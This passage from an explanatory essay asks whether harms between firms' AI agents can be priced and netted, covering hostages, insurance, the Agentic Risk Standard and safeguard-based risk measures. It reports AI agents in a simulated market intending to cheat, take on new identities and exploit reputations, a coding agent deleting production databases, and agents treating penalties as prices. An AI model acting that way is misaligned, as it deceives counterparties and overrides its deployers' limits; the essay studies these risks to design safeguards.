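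Data protection law also limits releases. The manufacturer may free the haulier from its contractual promise to delete the household list after thirty days, but it cannot waive the haulier's legal duty not to keep personal data for longer than needed. If a failing firm gives up a valuable right for little in return and later enters insolvency, English law lets a court undo the deal to protect the firm's creditors.

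### Hostages

Even when two parties' promises cannot be offset against each other, exchanging them may make each party more likely to keep its own. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms support risky exchanges by giving each other something like hostages. A party that would lose something valuable by breaking its word has a reason to keep it.

Suppose the haulier has to build €8,000 worth of racks that fit only this manufacturer's heat pumps. Making the deliveries costs another €4,000, and the manufacturer will pay €12,000 on completion. After the racks are built, demand falls, and the deliveries are now worth only €7,000 to the manufacturer. It would rather cancel than pay €12,000, even though the deliveries are still worth more than the €4,000 it would cost to make them.

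Now suppose the manufacturer has left €8,000 with the haulier, which the haulier keeps if the manufacturer cancels. Cancelling would cost the manufacturer €8,000 and going ahead would cost it €12,000 − €7,000 = €5,000, so it would go ahead. If the deliveries were worth only €3,000, going ahead would cost €9,000 and the manufacturer would cancel, which is also the better outcome because the deliveries would cost more than they were worth. In Williamson's model, a hostage equal to the specialised investment leads the buyer to the efficient choice in both cases.

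Williamson added that a good hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder. A king who loves his two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. By this standard, the haulier's capacity figures are a poor hostage, because the manufacturer could profit from them. The haulier's reputation is a better one, because a customer gains little by destroying it.

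Two parties can each hold a hostage from the other. Williamson described Canadian oil companies that supplied each other with petrol in different regions, so each depended on the other. This works because both exposures remain in place. If a clearing house could net them to zero, each firm would get its hostage back but lose its hold over the other. Mutual deterrence is therefore a reason to leave exposures gross, and it makes a breach less likely but no less harmful.

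### When the threat fails

Mutual exposure sometimes deters honest behaviour. eBay once let buyers and sellers rate each other, and a seller who deserved a bad rating could threaten to give the buyer one in return. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) reports that this was such a problem that eBay limited sellers to positive feedback in January 2008. The threats had protected both parties' scores but deprived later buyers of honest ratings.

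A threat also does little to deter somebody who is about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which agents running GPT-4o, an older model, sold goods whose quality was hidden from buyers. When ratings were the only check on sellers, all of them showed an intention to cheat before leaving the market. About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 23% to use a reputation built on small sales to cheat on large ones. These figures come from the sellers' answers to questions, and the questions may have suggested some of these ideas.

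The sellers cheated less when they could stake money on their claims. In some runs, a seller could stake $8 on a claim of high quality and would lose it if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. Passing off a poor product earned $6, so a seller caught cheating on a staked sale lost $2 overall. With stakes available, the average number of fraudulent sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0. In a simulated price war, however, the averages were 8.0 with stakes and 9.8 without, too close to tell apart with only five runs each.

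Anonymity weakens the threat further, as MJ Rathbun's operator showed, and so does secrecy. If the manufacturer's agent quietly uses the capacity figures to bargain with a rival haulier, the first haulier may never learn why it lost the business and so be unable to punish the breach.

Accidents are the hardest case, because an agent that reveals a secret after misreading an instruction has not weighed the gain against the penalty. Suppose each firm's agent has a 2% chance of such a leak every month. The chance that at least one of the two agents leaks a secret within a year is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%, however much each firm fears retaliation. That fear may lead the deployers to test their agents more carefully or give them fewer secrets, which would lower the 2%, but it cannot influence an error once the agent is making it.

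Retaliation after an accident only adds to the harm. If the manufacturer's agent accidentally discloses the haulier's capacity figures, the haulier could respond by publishing the household list. The manufacturer would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps lose customers, but most of the harm would fall on the 300 householders, who never agreed to let their details be used as leverage.

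## Can these harms be priced in money so that they net after all?

Two firms that have leaked each other's secrets can offset the damages they owe each other, even though the leaks themselves don't cancel. Close-out netting already converts gold and currency contracts into sums of money before subtracting them. If somebody could price every harm an agent causes, a clearing house could net leaks, false accusations and broken promises along with unpaid invoices.

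### Damages and agreed sums

Courts regularly price harms that nobody can undo. English judges use published guidelines that give a range of sums for each kind of injury, from a broken finger to blindness. Once the judge sets a figure, the defendant owes an ordinary debt.

Leaked data can have a price too. California's privacy law originally let consumers claim between $100 and $750 each after certain data breaches without proving a loss, and the state now adjusts those sums for inflation. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a claim by a Facebook user whose details strangers had collected and posted online. It held that losing control of the data was itself a harm and suggested about €100 in compensation.

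Firms can also agree on a price in advance. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay had cost the operator nothing directly. The charge served a legitimate purpose, keeping spaces free for other shoppers, and was not out of all proportion to it. An agreed sum therefore does not have to match the harm, so two firms can set one without first working out what a leak is worth.

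Suppose that under the heat-pump contract the haulier owes €100 for each household record it leaks, and the manufacturer owes €5,000 if it discloses the haulier's capacity figures. The haulier's agent accidentally leaks 30 records, and the manufacturer's agent accidentally discloses the figures. The haulier now owes €3,000 and the manufacturer owes €5,000, so the manufacturer can settle both debts by paying the haulier €2,000. These debts pass all five tests, because the same two firms owe each other definite sums of money that neither has paid and that no rule protects from set-off.

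### How wheat became interchangeable

Wheat also had to be graded before traders could net it. Early shipments reached Chicago in sacks that kept each farmer's grain separate, so a buyer bought a particular farmer's wheat. In the 1850s, the Chicago Board of Trade, which ran the city's grain exchange, began dividing wheat into grades, which let warehouses mix grain from many farms. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a 1923 case that an owner who presented a warehouse receipt in Chicago received grain other than what he had shipped.

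Grading made netting possible. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Christie Grain* (1905) records that at least three quarters of the transactions in the grain pit ended without anyone handing over grain. Traders often settled in a ring. If A had sold 5,000 bushels of May wheat to B, B had sold the same amount to C, C to D, and D to A, the clerks used novation to replace B with D as A's buyer. A's sale to D then cancelled A's purchase from D, leaving only the difference in price to be paid.

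The Board's opponents argued that trades without delivery were just bets. Justice Holmes, writing for the Court, disagreed: "Set-off has all the effects of delivery." If the traders had delivered the wheat, it would have gone round the ring and back to the trader who first delivered it.

By Holmes's reasoning, two obligations can cancel if performing both would leave everyone where they were. Two opposite deliveries of the same grade of wheat meet this test. Two opposite leaks do not, but if each leak creates a debt of €100, the debts can cancel.

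Exchanges can grade wheat because millers care about a few properties that an inspector can find in the grain. They could not grade leaks the same way, with email addresses in one grade and medical records in another, because the harm from a leaked address depends on the context.

The lawsuit was about leaked information. The Board sold its price quotations on condition that buyers kept them from unauthorised dealers, but the defendants had obtained the quotations anyway. The Board won an order to stop them using the quotations. In the same judgment, the court let traders settle wheat contracts by paying differences but protected the information by ordering the defendants not to use it.

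### The Agentic Risk Standard, step by step

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Agentic Risk Standard, a procedure for holding payments and compensating users when an agent fails. In its example, a user's assistant agent hires another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

1. **Agreement.** Andy's assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the other agent asks for $2, and they settle on $2. Both sign an agreement that defines success, the deadline and the conditions for a refund.
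2. **Escrow.** Andy's assistant locks the $2 in an account that neither side can draw on alone.
3. **Underwriting.** The $10 has to leave Andy's account before anyone can check the result, so escrow cannot protect it. An underwriter, which takes on the risk for a fee, assesses the job. It asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the hired agent for $1 in collateral.
4. **Collateral.** Andy pays the premium and the hired agent locks up the $1. If it refuses, Andy can cancel the job or go ahead without cover.
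5. **Execution.** The system releases the $10, and the hired agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
6. **Evaluation and payment.** An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the hired agent receives its fee and its collateral. If a covered failure occurred, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy limit.

Suppose the hired agent sends the $10 to the wrong account and the policy covers this. Andy gets back the $2 fee and receives $10 in compensation, $1 from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter, so he loses only the $0.20 premium. The standard turns a failure into a definite debt, which a clearing house could then net, though the standard does no netting itself.

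The underwriter has to set the premium and the collateral before it knows the outcome. In the simulation that Hua and colleagues ran, the collateral is a share c of the money at risk, M, and c rises with the estimated chance of failure, p. The premium covers the expected loss that remains, plus a margin λ:

premium = p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ)

If M is $1,000, p is 10%, c is 27% and λ is 20%, the hired agent posts $270 and the user pays about $88. Estimating p badly is expensive. Over 5,000 simulated jobs, an underwriter that missed every risk charged no premium, attracted 82% of users and lost about $67,500, while one that knew every risk exactly but added no margin ended about $1,400 in deficit. Adding a margin kept the underwriter solvent but drove users away. Raising the margin λ from zero to 100% cut the share of users who bought cover from 45% to 13%, and the reduction in total user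 losses shrank from 61% to 24%.

In every simulated failure, the loss was the money released, so the underwriter only had to estimate how likely a failure was. With a leaked diagnosis, the underwriter would also have to estimate how much the leak would cost.

### Is the extension to other assets "straightforward"?

Hua and colleagues explain in a footnote that they focus on monetary assets to keep the loss model clear. They add that extending it to non-monetary assets "is straightforward but is highly context-dependent and personalized". Later, they acknowledge that privacy harm, defamation and psychological harm have no agreed measure in money, and call for research into measurable stand-ins that contracts could use.

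The footnote is right about the payment mechanism. An agreement could promise €100 for each leaked record, and the escrow, collateral and claim would work as they do for Andy's $10. But it is hard to choose the amount. A figure that depends on the context and the person has to be set separately for each householder, which defeats much of the purpose of a standard price.

Evidence of these harms can also come too late. A bank's receipt shows within minutes whether Andy's money reached the right account, but a leaked diagnosis may do no harm for three years and then lead to somebody losing a job, long after the period for claims has closed. Some leaks are easier to price, and Hua and colleagues give the example of leaked login details whose effects can be measured directly.

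The procedure also makes no provision for the person the data is about, because only the party that requested the job can file a claim. If the haulier's agent leaks the householder's diagnosis while working for the manufacturer, only the manufacturer could claim, not the householder.

### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

Insurers have the most experience pricing uncertain losses, so their policies offer some evidence of which agent harms have a workable price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey.

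As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents reportedly came from "silent coverage", meaning older policies that don't mention AI but may still pay for its mistakes. Nobody had set a premium for that risk.

Many insurers are now trying to remove it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest, which stops general liability policies from covering bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The last category normally includes libel and publishing private information, two of the harms that agents can cause most easily. The insurer Berkley has a wider "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of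 AI, for policies that cover directors and professional errors.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trout and colleagues found that American regulators had approved over 80% of the exclusion forms insurers filed, but one of the people who wrote the standard wording told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were using it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. The law firm Fenwick compares the situation with cyber insurance, where insurers first covered losses under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, and then sold separate policies.

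Some insurers already sell separate policies for AI. According to Trout and colleagues, these cover invented answers, data leakage, copyright infringement and reputational harm, with limits of up to $50 million. Insurers are therefore willing to price some harms that do not net. But a limit is only the most an insurer will pay, so it is little guide to what a damaged reputation is worth.

Disputes over policy wording are likely. In April, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS, and Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, uses the case to ask which of a firm's policies should pay. Cyber insurers have spent years defining a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), but an agent that misuses access its own deployer gave it doesn't fit the usual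 idea of a hack. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions. If an agent plans a route and a tired driver crashes on it, an insurer and its customer could easily disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI.

Past claims are little help in pricing these harms. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so loss records soon describe agents that are no longer in use. They suggest testing each agent regularly and using the results to fill in some of the missing data.

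In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show how much the price depends on context. In their simulation, charging the same premium for every job done by the same product gave an average error of $17,700 per job. Accounting for the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions cut the error to $569. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

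Xu and colleagues compared their premiums with losses that their own rules had generated, because no records of completed insurance claims for agents exist yet. The $569 therefore doesn't show that anyone can price real harm so precisely. Their rules also assume that an action that only reads data can't cause a claimable loss, so a web fetch that revealed a householder's name in the page address could count as harmless.

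Even accurate insurance would not net one firm's loss against another's. If two insured firms lose $1 million and $800,000 through each other's leaks, their insurers pay out $1.8 million, not the $200,000 difference. The insurers might then claim the money back from the firms at fault, and those claims could be netted against each other.

### Ten thousand records against eight thousand

Suppose company A's agent leaks 10,000 records about B's customers, and B's agent leaks 8,000 records about A's customers. Nobody is a customer of both. The companies have agreed to pay each other $100 for each leaked record, so A owes B $1,000,000 and B owes A $800,000. After netting, A pays B $200,000.

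All 18,000 people are still exposed, and because they were not parties to the agreement, each keeps any claim they have. If each is entitled to $100, their claims total $1.8 million, nine times the net payment.

The net payment also depends on whether the two sets of records are worth the same. If each record A leaked costs a dollars and each record B leaked costs b dollars, then:

payment from A to B = 10,000a − 8,000b

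| Price of each record A leaked | Price of each record B leaked | A owes B | B owes A | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $100,000 | $80,000 | A pays $20,000 |
| $100 | $100 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | A pays $200,000 |
| $100 | $125 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | None |
| $100 | $150 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | B pays $200,000 |
| $20 | $200 | $200,000 | $1,600,000 | B pays $1,400,000 |

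If every record has the same price, A always pays, and the price affects only the amount. If the prices differ, B pays once b is more than 25% higher than a. The last row might apply if A leaked email addresses and B leaked medical records. The third row is the most misleading, because a ledger of net payments only would have no entry for two leaks that together exposed 18,000 people.

Netting the money can still work well. Suppose each company pays its own customers $100 each. B pays its customers $1,000,000 and receives $200,000 from A, so it spends $800,000 overall, the cost of the leak it caused. A pays $800,000 to its customers and $200,000 to B, a total of $1,000,000, which is the cost of the leak A caused. Every customer gets $100, and the companies need only one payment between them instead of two.

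This depends on both companies paying their customers. If B takes the $200,000 and then fails, its customers are still owed $1,000,000. They may be able to sue A, since A leaked their records, but A has already given B full credit for that leak and could pay for it twice.

### Wetlands by the acre

For decades, environmental regulators have tried to trade unlike harms in a common unit. *Apples for Oranges* (Salzman and Ruhl, 2001) examines what such units leave out. In the United States, a developer who destroys a wetland can often compensate by paying to restore another elsewhere. The rules call for equal value and function, but most trades are measured only in acres. An acre that protected a town from floods can therefore be exchanged for one that protects hardly anyone.

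Salzman and Ruhl compare this to children trading marbles. If the marbles differ only in colour, the children can trade fairly by counting the marbles of each colour. If some marbles are also radioactive, the count misses the most important difference, and a child can make trades that look fair but end up with a highly radioactive pile.

They identify three ways units can differ: place, type and time. One programme they discuss let refineries emit more of certain fumes if emissions from vehicles fell. Vehicles spread their fumes over a wide area, while a refinery concentrates them on its neighbours. Refinery fumes may also be more likely to cause cancer, and the two sources peak at different times.

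Leaked records also differ in who receives them, what they reveal and how long they stay sensitive. Pricing every record at $100 does not account for these differences, just as measuring land by the acre does not account for differences between plots.

A more detailed price list would help, and some wetland schemes require four or five restored acres for each one destroyed. But a higher ratio only gives more wetland to other people, without protecting the town that lost its flood defence.

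Trading works better when the units are alike. American power stations could trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and in 1995 they emitted 40% less than their permits allowed. Economists estimated that trading cut the cost of compliance by up to 40%. A tonne of sulphur dioxide is a much better unit than an acre of wetland, although it also doesn't account for where the acid rain falls.

Environmental trading can also offset a harm with something that benefits somebody, whereas netting leaks would only set one harm against another. Salzman and Ruhl discuss an example in a later article, the American policy of "no net loss" of wetlands, under which restored wetlands are supposed to make up for destroyed ones.

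### When a price becomes permission

A fixed price can also change what people are allowed to do. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways in which the law protects a right:

- Under a **property rule**, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its holder, who can name a price or refuse to sell.
- Under a **liability rule**, anyone may take or destroy the right by paying a price that a court or another public body sets.
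- Under an **inalienability rule**, the holder may not sell the right, even to a willing buyer.

All three can protect the same house. Its owner can refuse to sell to a neighbour, the government may be able to take it for compensation, and the law may not recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

The haulier's capacity figures are at first protected by something like a property rule, because the manufacturer needs the haulier's agreement to use them in bargaining. If the contract only sets a €5,000 charge for misuse, and the manufacturer's agent treats that charge as a cost, the agent will act as if a liability rule applied. If misusing the figures is worth €8,000 to the manufacturer, it would gain €3,000 after paying the charge, even if the haulier would not have sold them for less than €20,000.

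People sometimes respond to a price in this way too. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment in which some day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for collecting children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A larger charge might have worked better, but English courts will not enforce one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

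TOTM's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* explains that property rules suit cases in which a right is hard to value in advance and negotiation is easy. Dealings between agents fit that description fairly well. An agent that wants to share the capacity figures can ask the haulier's agent for permission in seconds, so there is less need for a fixed price that lets it share them without asking. However, *Optional Law in Property* reviews later work that disputes that property rules are more efficient when negotiation is easy.

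The householders' rights are harder to price. A householder can consent to the use of her medical details, but EU law lets her withdraw that consent at any time, and she cannot waive this right. The manufacturer and the haulier have even less power to sell it for her. They can agree between themselves on what a leak will cost, but that agreement does not permit either of them to leak.

### Harms that courts call irreparable

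Courts often prefer to prevent a harm when money would be a poor remedy. In eBay v. MercExchange (2006), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a claimant seeking a permanent injunction must show, among other things, an irreparable injury for which damages are inadequate. The threatened disclosure of a trade secret is a common example of such an injury, since nobody can make the information secret again.

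An injunction is of little use after the secret is out. In 1988, the House of Lords refused to continue barring British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, because the book was already available abroad. After publication, money may be the only remedy left. Calling a harm "irreparable" therefore means that money is a second-best remedy and that a court will try to stop the harm if it still can, though it can also award money for the harm.

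A clearing house that only priced and netted harms would always offer this second-best remedy. It also could not act during the short period when stopping the haulier's agent from sending a message would do more good than any later payment.

### When netting the claims is enough

Pricing the harms lets two firms net their claims for compensation, but it doesn't undo the leaks, false statements and cancelled bookings behind those claims. Netting the claims is enough when only the two firms are harmed, money makes up for their losses, and both can pay. Late deliveries, wasted journeys and the cost of restoring deleted records usually meet these conditions. A leaked price list may also meet them if the firm that owns it cares only about lost profit.

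Firms can sometimes deal with such claims without pricing each one. British motor insurers long used "knock-for-knock" agreements, under which each insurer paid for damage to its own customers' cars, regardless of who caused the accident. Over thousands of accidents, the claims between two large insurers were likely to be roughly equal, so pursuing each one would have cost more than it was worth. Offshore oil contracts often contain a similar arrangement, in which each company pays for injuries to its own workers and damage to its own equipment.

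The manufacturer and the haulier could agree to a knock-for-knock arrangement, in which each bears its own losses, for small errors by their agents. But knock-for-knock suits frequent losses of similar size, and a single leak of the haulier's customer list could cost more than all the other errors in the contract put together. The arrangement also weakens each firm's reason to avoid harming the other.

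Neither a net payment between the two firms nor a knock-for-knock agreement is enough for the householder on dialysis. She can still claim compensation from whoever is liable, and may accept €100 or much more. The haulage company will still know about her illness no matter how the firms settle their accounts.

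## How can exposures that do not net be measured?

The payments in the heat-pump order net to a single payment of €10,000 from the manufacturer to the haulier. The simplest way to record the other exposures is to count each kind separately and add the two sides' counts instead of offsetting them.

| Kind of exposure | Manufacturer's agent | Haulier's agent | Gross total | Result of subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
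| Money owed | €12,000 | €2,000 | €14,000 | €10,000 |
| People whose medical details it leaked | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Household records it sent to the other firm | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Bookings it cancelled beyond recall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Promises it made that are still to be kept | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the last column, the first zero represents two people whose illnesses are known to a firm that should not know about them, and the second represents two promises that either firm could still break.

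Gross totals still require a decision about what to count. If the haulier forwards the household list to a subcontractor, the list still covers 300 people, but there are now 600 copies of their records. The number of people is a better guide to how much harm a leak could do, while the number of copies is a better guide to how likely a leak is. The totals also leave out probability, so they cannot show how much a safeguard would help.

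### What bank capital can do

The fullest formal treatment of the problem comes from two economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, begin with bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before the bank's creditors lose anything. They argue that nothing can play this role for agents, because capital depends on three properties that agent harm lacks:

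- **A common unit.** A bank's losses and its capital are both sums of money. An agent may leak records, misdirect a payment and break a rule in one session, and there is no agreed exchange rate between the three.
- **Additive absorption.** A euro of capital covers a euro of loss wherever the loss arises. Hours of human review cannot be spent as backups, and each safeguard removes a share of the harm, not a fixed amount.
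- **Reversibility.** Money that arrives later can make good a loss of money, but no reserve can recall a leaked file.

Courts and insurers put prices on such harms, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that a fixed exchange rate only hides a value judgement inside a constant.

### A set of safeguards in place of a number

Their alternative starts with a harm vector X, a list with one entry for each kind of harm. In their example, the entries are dollars lost, an index of data exposed and an index of rules broken. If m is a combination of safeguards, such as a certain amount of human review and a certain ability to undo actions, then X(m) is the harm that remains with those safeguards in place.

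The deployer then defines an acceptance set, A, which contains every pattern of remaining harm it is willing to live with. Nagaraj and Lee build theirs from a limit on each kind of harm and a cap on the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The risk measure is:

ρ(X) = { m : X(m) is in A }

An agent's risk is measured as the set of all safeguard combinations that would make the agent acceptable. A more dangerous agent has a smaller set, and an agent that no safeguards could make acceptable has an empty one. At the edge of the set, a deployer who weakens one safeguard must strengthen another to keep the agent acceptable.

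Mathematicians developed set-valued measures for finance. Hamel, Heyde and Rudloff (2010), in *Set-valued risk measures for conical market models*, studied markets in which exchanging one asset for another costs money. A regulator in such a market might accept a deposit of €100, $120, or €50 together with $60, so the measure includes all three. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (2015) also measures risk by the set of capital allocations that a regulator would accept.

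### Why a unit of safeguards does not remove a unit of risk

Ordinary measures of financial risk follow a rule called cash invariance:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

In this formula, X is a firm's uncertain future position, m is a sum of cash and ρ(X) is the reserve the firm must hold. If the firm needs a reserve of €100 and adds €30 in cash, it needs another €70.

*Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (El Karoui and Ravanelli, 2007) points out that the rule that an extra euro reduces the required reserve by exactly a euro works only if the reserve and the loss are in the same unit. A euro set aside today is not quite the same as a euro lost next year, because nobody knows how much interest it will earn by then. The paper proposes a weaker rule, under which an extra euro reduces the required reserve by at most a euro.

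Cash invariance can hold with several units. Hamel and colleagues kept a version of it for deposits in several currencies, since a deposit of euros and dollars still offsets losses in euros and dollars one for one. The rule fails for agents because each safeguard removes a fraction of the remaining harm rather than a fixed amount, so each additional safeguard removes less harm even if it is as good as the earlier ones. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch 60% of an agent's bad messages. Out of 100 bad messages, the first reviewer stops 60, the second stops 24 of the remaining 40, and the third stops fewer than 10.

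Extra review also had diminishing returns in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation. Each extra unit reduced the 99th-percentile loss by $4,056 when there was little review, but by only $589 near the maximum.

Nagaraj and Lee do allow some subtraction within one kind of reversible harm, where a deployer can subtract what safeguards could put right from the harm an agent could do. Suppose an agent can change 300 delivery slots and staff can restore 450. With the weights from one of their examples, the agent would put only 90 slots at risk on a calm day, leaving 360 restorations to spare. Under attack, the agent gains access it does not normally use and puts 660 slots at risk, while the overstretched staff can restore only 180, a shortfall of 480. This calculation nets harm against safeguards, not one firm's harm against another's, and Nagaraj and Lee do not extend it across kinds of harm or to irreversible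 harm.

### Harms that arrive together

Separate totals for each kind of harm cannot show whether the harms happen to the same customers. Suppose two agents each leak a customer's data in 1% of jobs and lose a customer's booking in 1% of jobs. The first agent always does both to the same customer, and the second never does. Over 1,000 jobs, each agent causes about ten leaks and ten lost bookings, but the first harms about ten customers in both ways, while the second harms about twenty in one way each.

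Ararat and Feinstein (2024) prove a limit on separate totals in *On the Separability of Vector-Valued Risk Measures*. If a measure gives one figure for each kind of loss and meets some standard conditions, such as never penalising diversification, each figure can depend only on its own kind of loss, so the figures cannot reflect whether different losses occur together. A set-valued measure can, but choosing one option from the set requires a further rule.

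Nagaraj and Lee's rule is to choose the cheapest combination of safeguards, but each limit in their acceptance set applies to a single kind of harm. Once the safeguards are fixed, those limits would not distinguish between the two agents above. A deployer would have to add a joint limit to do that, for example on the chance that one customer suffers both harms. The set-valued form allows such a limit, but their example does not include one.

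### Half a million simulated sessions

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer service agent, each with 12 steps at which the agent could do harm. They chose the parameters to illustrate the theory rather than estimating them from a real system, so the patterns in the results matter more than the amounts.

In an ordinary session, the chance of a financially harmful action at each step, h, was 0.4%. The chance of at least one such action over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T, or about 5% for an ordinary session. About 3% of sessions were attacked. In those, h rose to 18%, which raised the chance of at least one harmful action to 91%. Attacks also made harm harder to reverse and widened its reach.

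Multiplying the average chance, average severity and average reach of harm gave an expected loss of $838 per session. The true average loss was $1,775, because all three rose in the same sessions. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

The simulation was then run with different amounts of two safeguards, human review and the ability to reverse or contain actions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Of these combinations, 53% were acceptable, falling to 38% when the attacker was one and a half times as strong. Below a review level of about 1, no amount of reversibility was enough, because only review could stop an irreversible payment here.

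The 53% depends on the scale and on which measure of loss the $2,500 financial limit applies to. Adding safeguards never makes an acceptable combination unacceptable, so a scale that ran to 6 would have given a higher share. Nagaraj and Lee first applied the limit to the 99th percentile, the loss that only one session in a hundred exceeds. When they applied it to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, the two safeguards could no longer meet it. With no safeguards, the 99th percentile was about $17,000 but the expected shortfall was about $166,000. The percentile does not reflect how large the losses above it are, and the worst sessions included irreversible payments of around $80,000.

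### 256 agents on one model

A bank with many unrelated borrowers needs less capital per loan than a bank with one, because the borrowers rarely all default together. Nagaraj and Lee tested whether the same is true of AI agents, looking only at recoverable financial losses. A single agent needed $2,245 of cover. Cover per agent fell to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782, about five times as much, when all 256 ran on one model.

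That gap follows from the correlation they assumed. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a simple formula for the effect. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and average correlation r, the variance of their average error is:

(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues gave 64 trading scenarios to seven different models and measured the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part had a variance of 0.021 for one model, and averaging across more models could not have brought the variance below 0.010, however many were added. If the errors had been independent, averaging across 256 agents would have brought it below 0.0001.

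Using different models therefore helps less than one might hope. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They convert these figures into an effective number of independent agents:

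effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten agents on different models to about 2.2. By the same formula, 256 copies of one model would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent agents, and 256 agents on different models to only 2.5. The correlation between agents may be even higher for larger models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

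Studies disagree about whether buying models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer agree more often when they are wrong. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider, but they compared only 21 pairs of models. Both studies found that more capable models had more in common.

The size of these correlations also depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from earlier studies, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. If 256 agents fail together, the loss is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, because switching some agents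 to another model will not help much with a task that is too hard for every model.

### Why safeguards after the event are not enough

Nagaraj and Lee's main theorem concerns irreversible harm. They divide safeguards into review, reversibility and prevention, which makes an action impossible, for example by never giving the haulier's agent the power to cancel standing bookings. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

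1. The total harm of each kind is the sum of separate contributions, and safeguards reduce each contribution by a known share.
2. Enough review or reversibility can bring recoverable harm as close to zero as the deployer likes.
3. Only prevention affects irreversible catastrophes, each of which causes at least a certain amount of harm, θ.
4. The limit applies to expected shortfall, and the deployer considers a finite list of attack scenarios.

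Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in the worst of those scenarios. If the limit covers the worst 1% of sessions, then without prevention the expected shortfall is at least:

θ × min(1, p / 0.01)

In the example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.594%. Catastrophes therefore make up 59.4% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss in those sessions is at least 0.594 × $50,000, or about $29,700. The limit is $2,500, so no amount of review or reversibility can bring the average within it. The simulated average was higher, at $147,979, because most catastrophes cost well over $50,000.

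The calculation also works for losses that are not measured in money. Suppose an agent leaks the full list of 300 households in 0.2% of its jobs. Those leaks make up a fifth of the worst 1% of jobs, so the worst 1% expose at least 300 × 0.2 = 60 households per job on average. If the deployer's limit for that average is five households, the deployer can tell before running the agent that log checks and deletion requests will not be enough.

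### Can review stop the act?

The result depends mostly on the third assumption, that only prevention can affect a catastrophe. It follows almost immediately that nothing else can reduce the risk. The theorem adds a quick way to check whether a particular limit is impossible to meet.

The assumption also conflicts with the simulation that produced the 53% figure. In that simulation, a reviewer who looked at a harmful action blocked it 90% of the time, even if it was irreversible. The simulation therefore shows that reversibility cannot replace review, whereas the theorem assumes that review is equally ineffective.

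Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share q of catastrophes, the minimum shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. At 90%, it falls from about $29,700 to $2,970, still just above the limit. At 92% it is below, so the theorem no longer rules out relying on review. If the simulated $147,979 is scaled down in the same way, review would have to block about 98.3% of catastrophes. Prevention may still be the sensible choice at these settings, but because review misses too many catastrophes, not because it cannot work.

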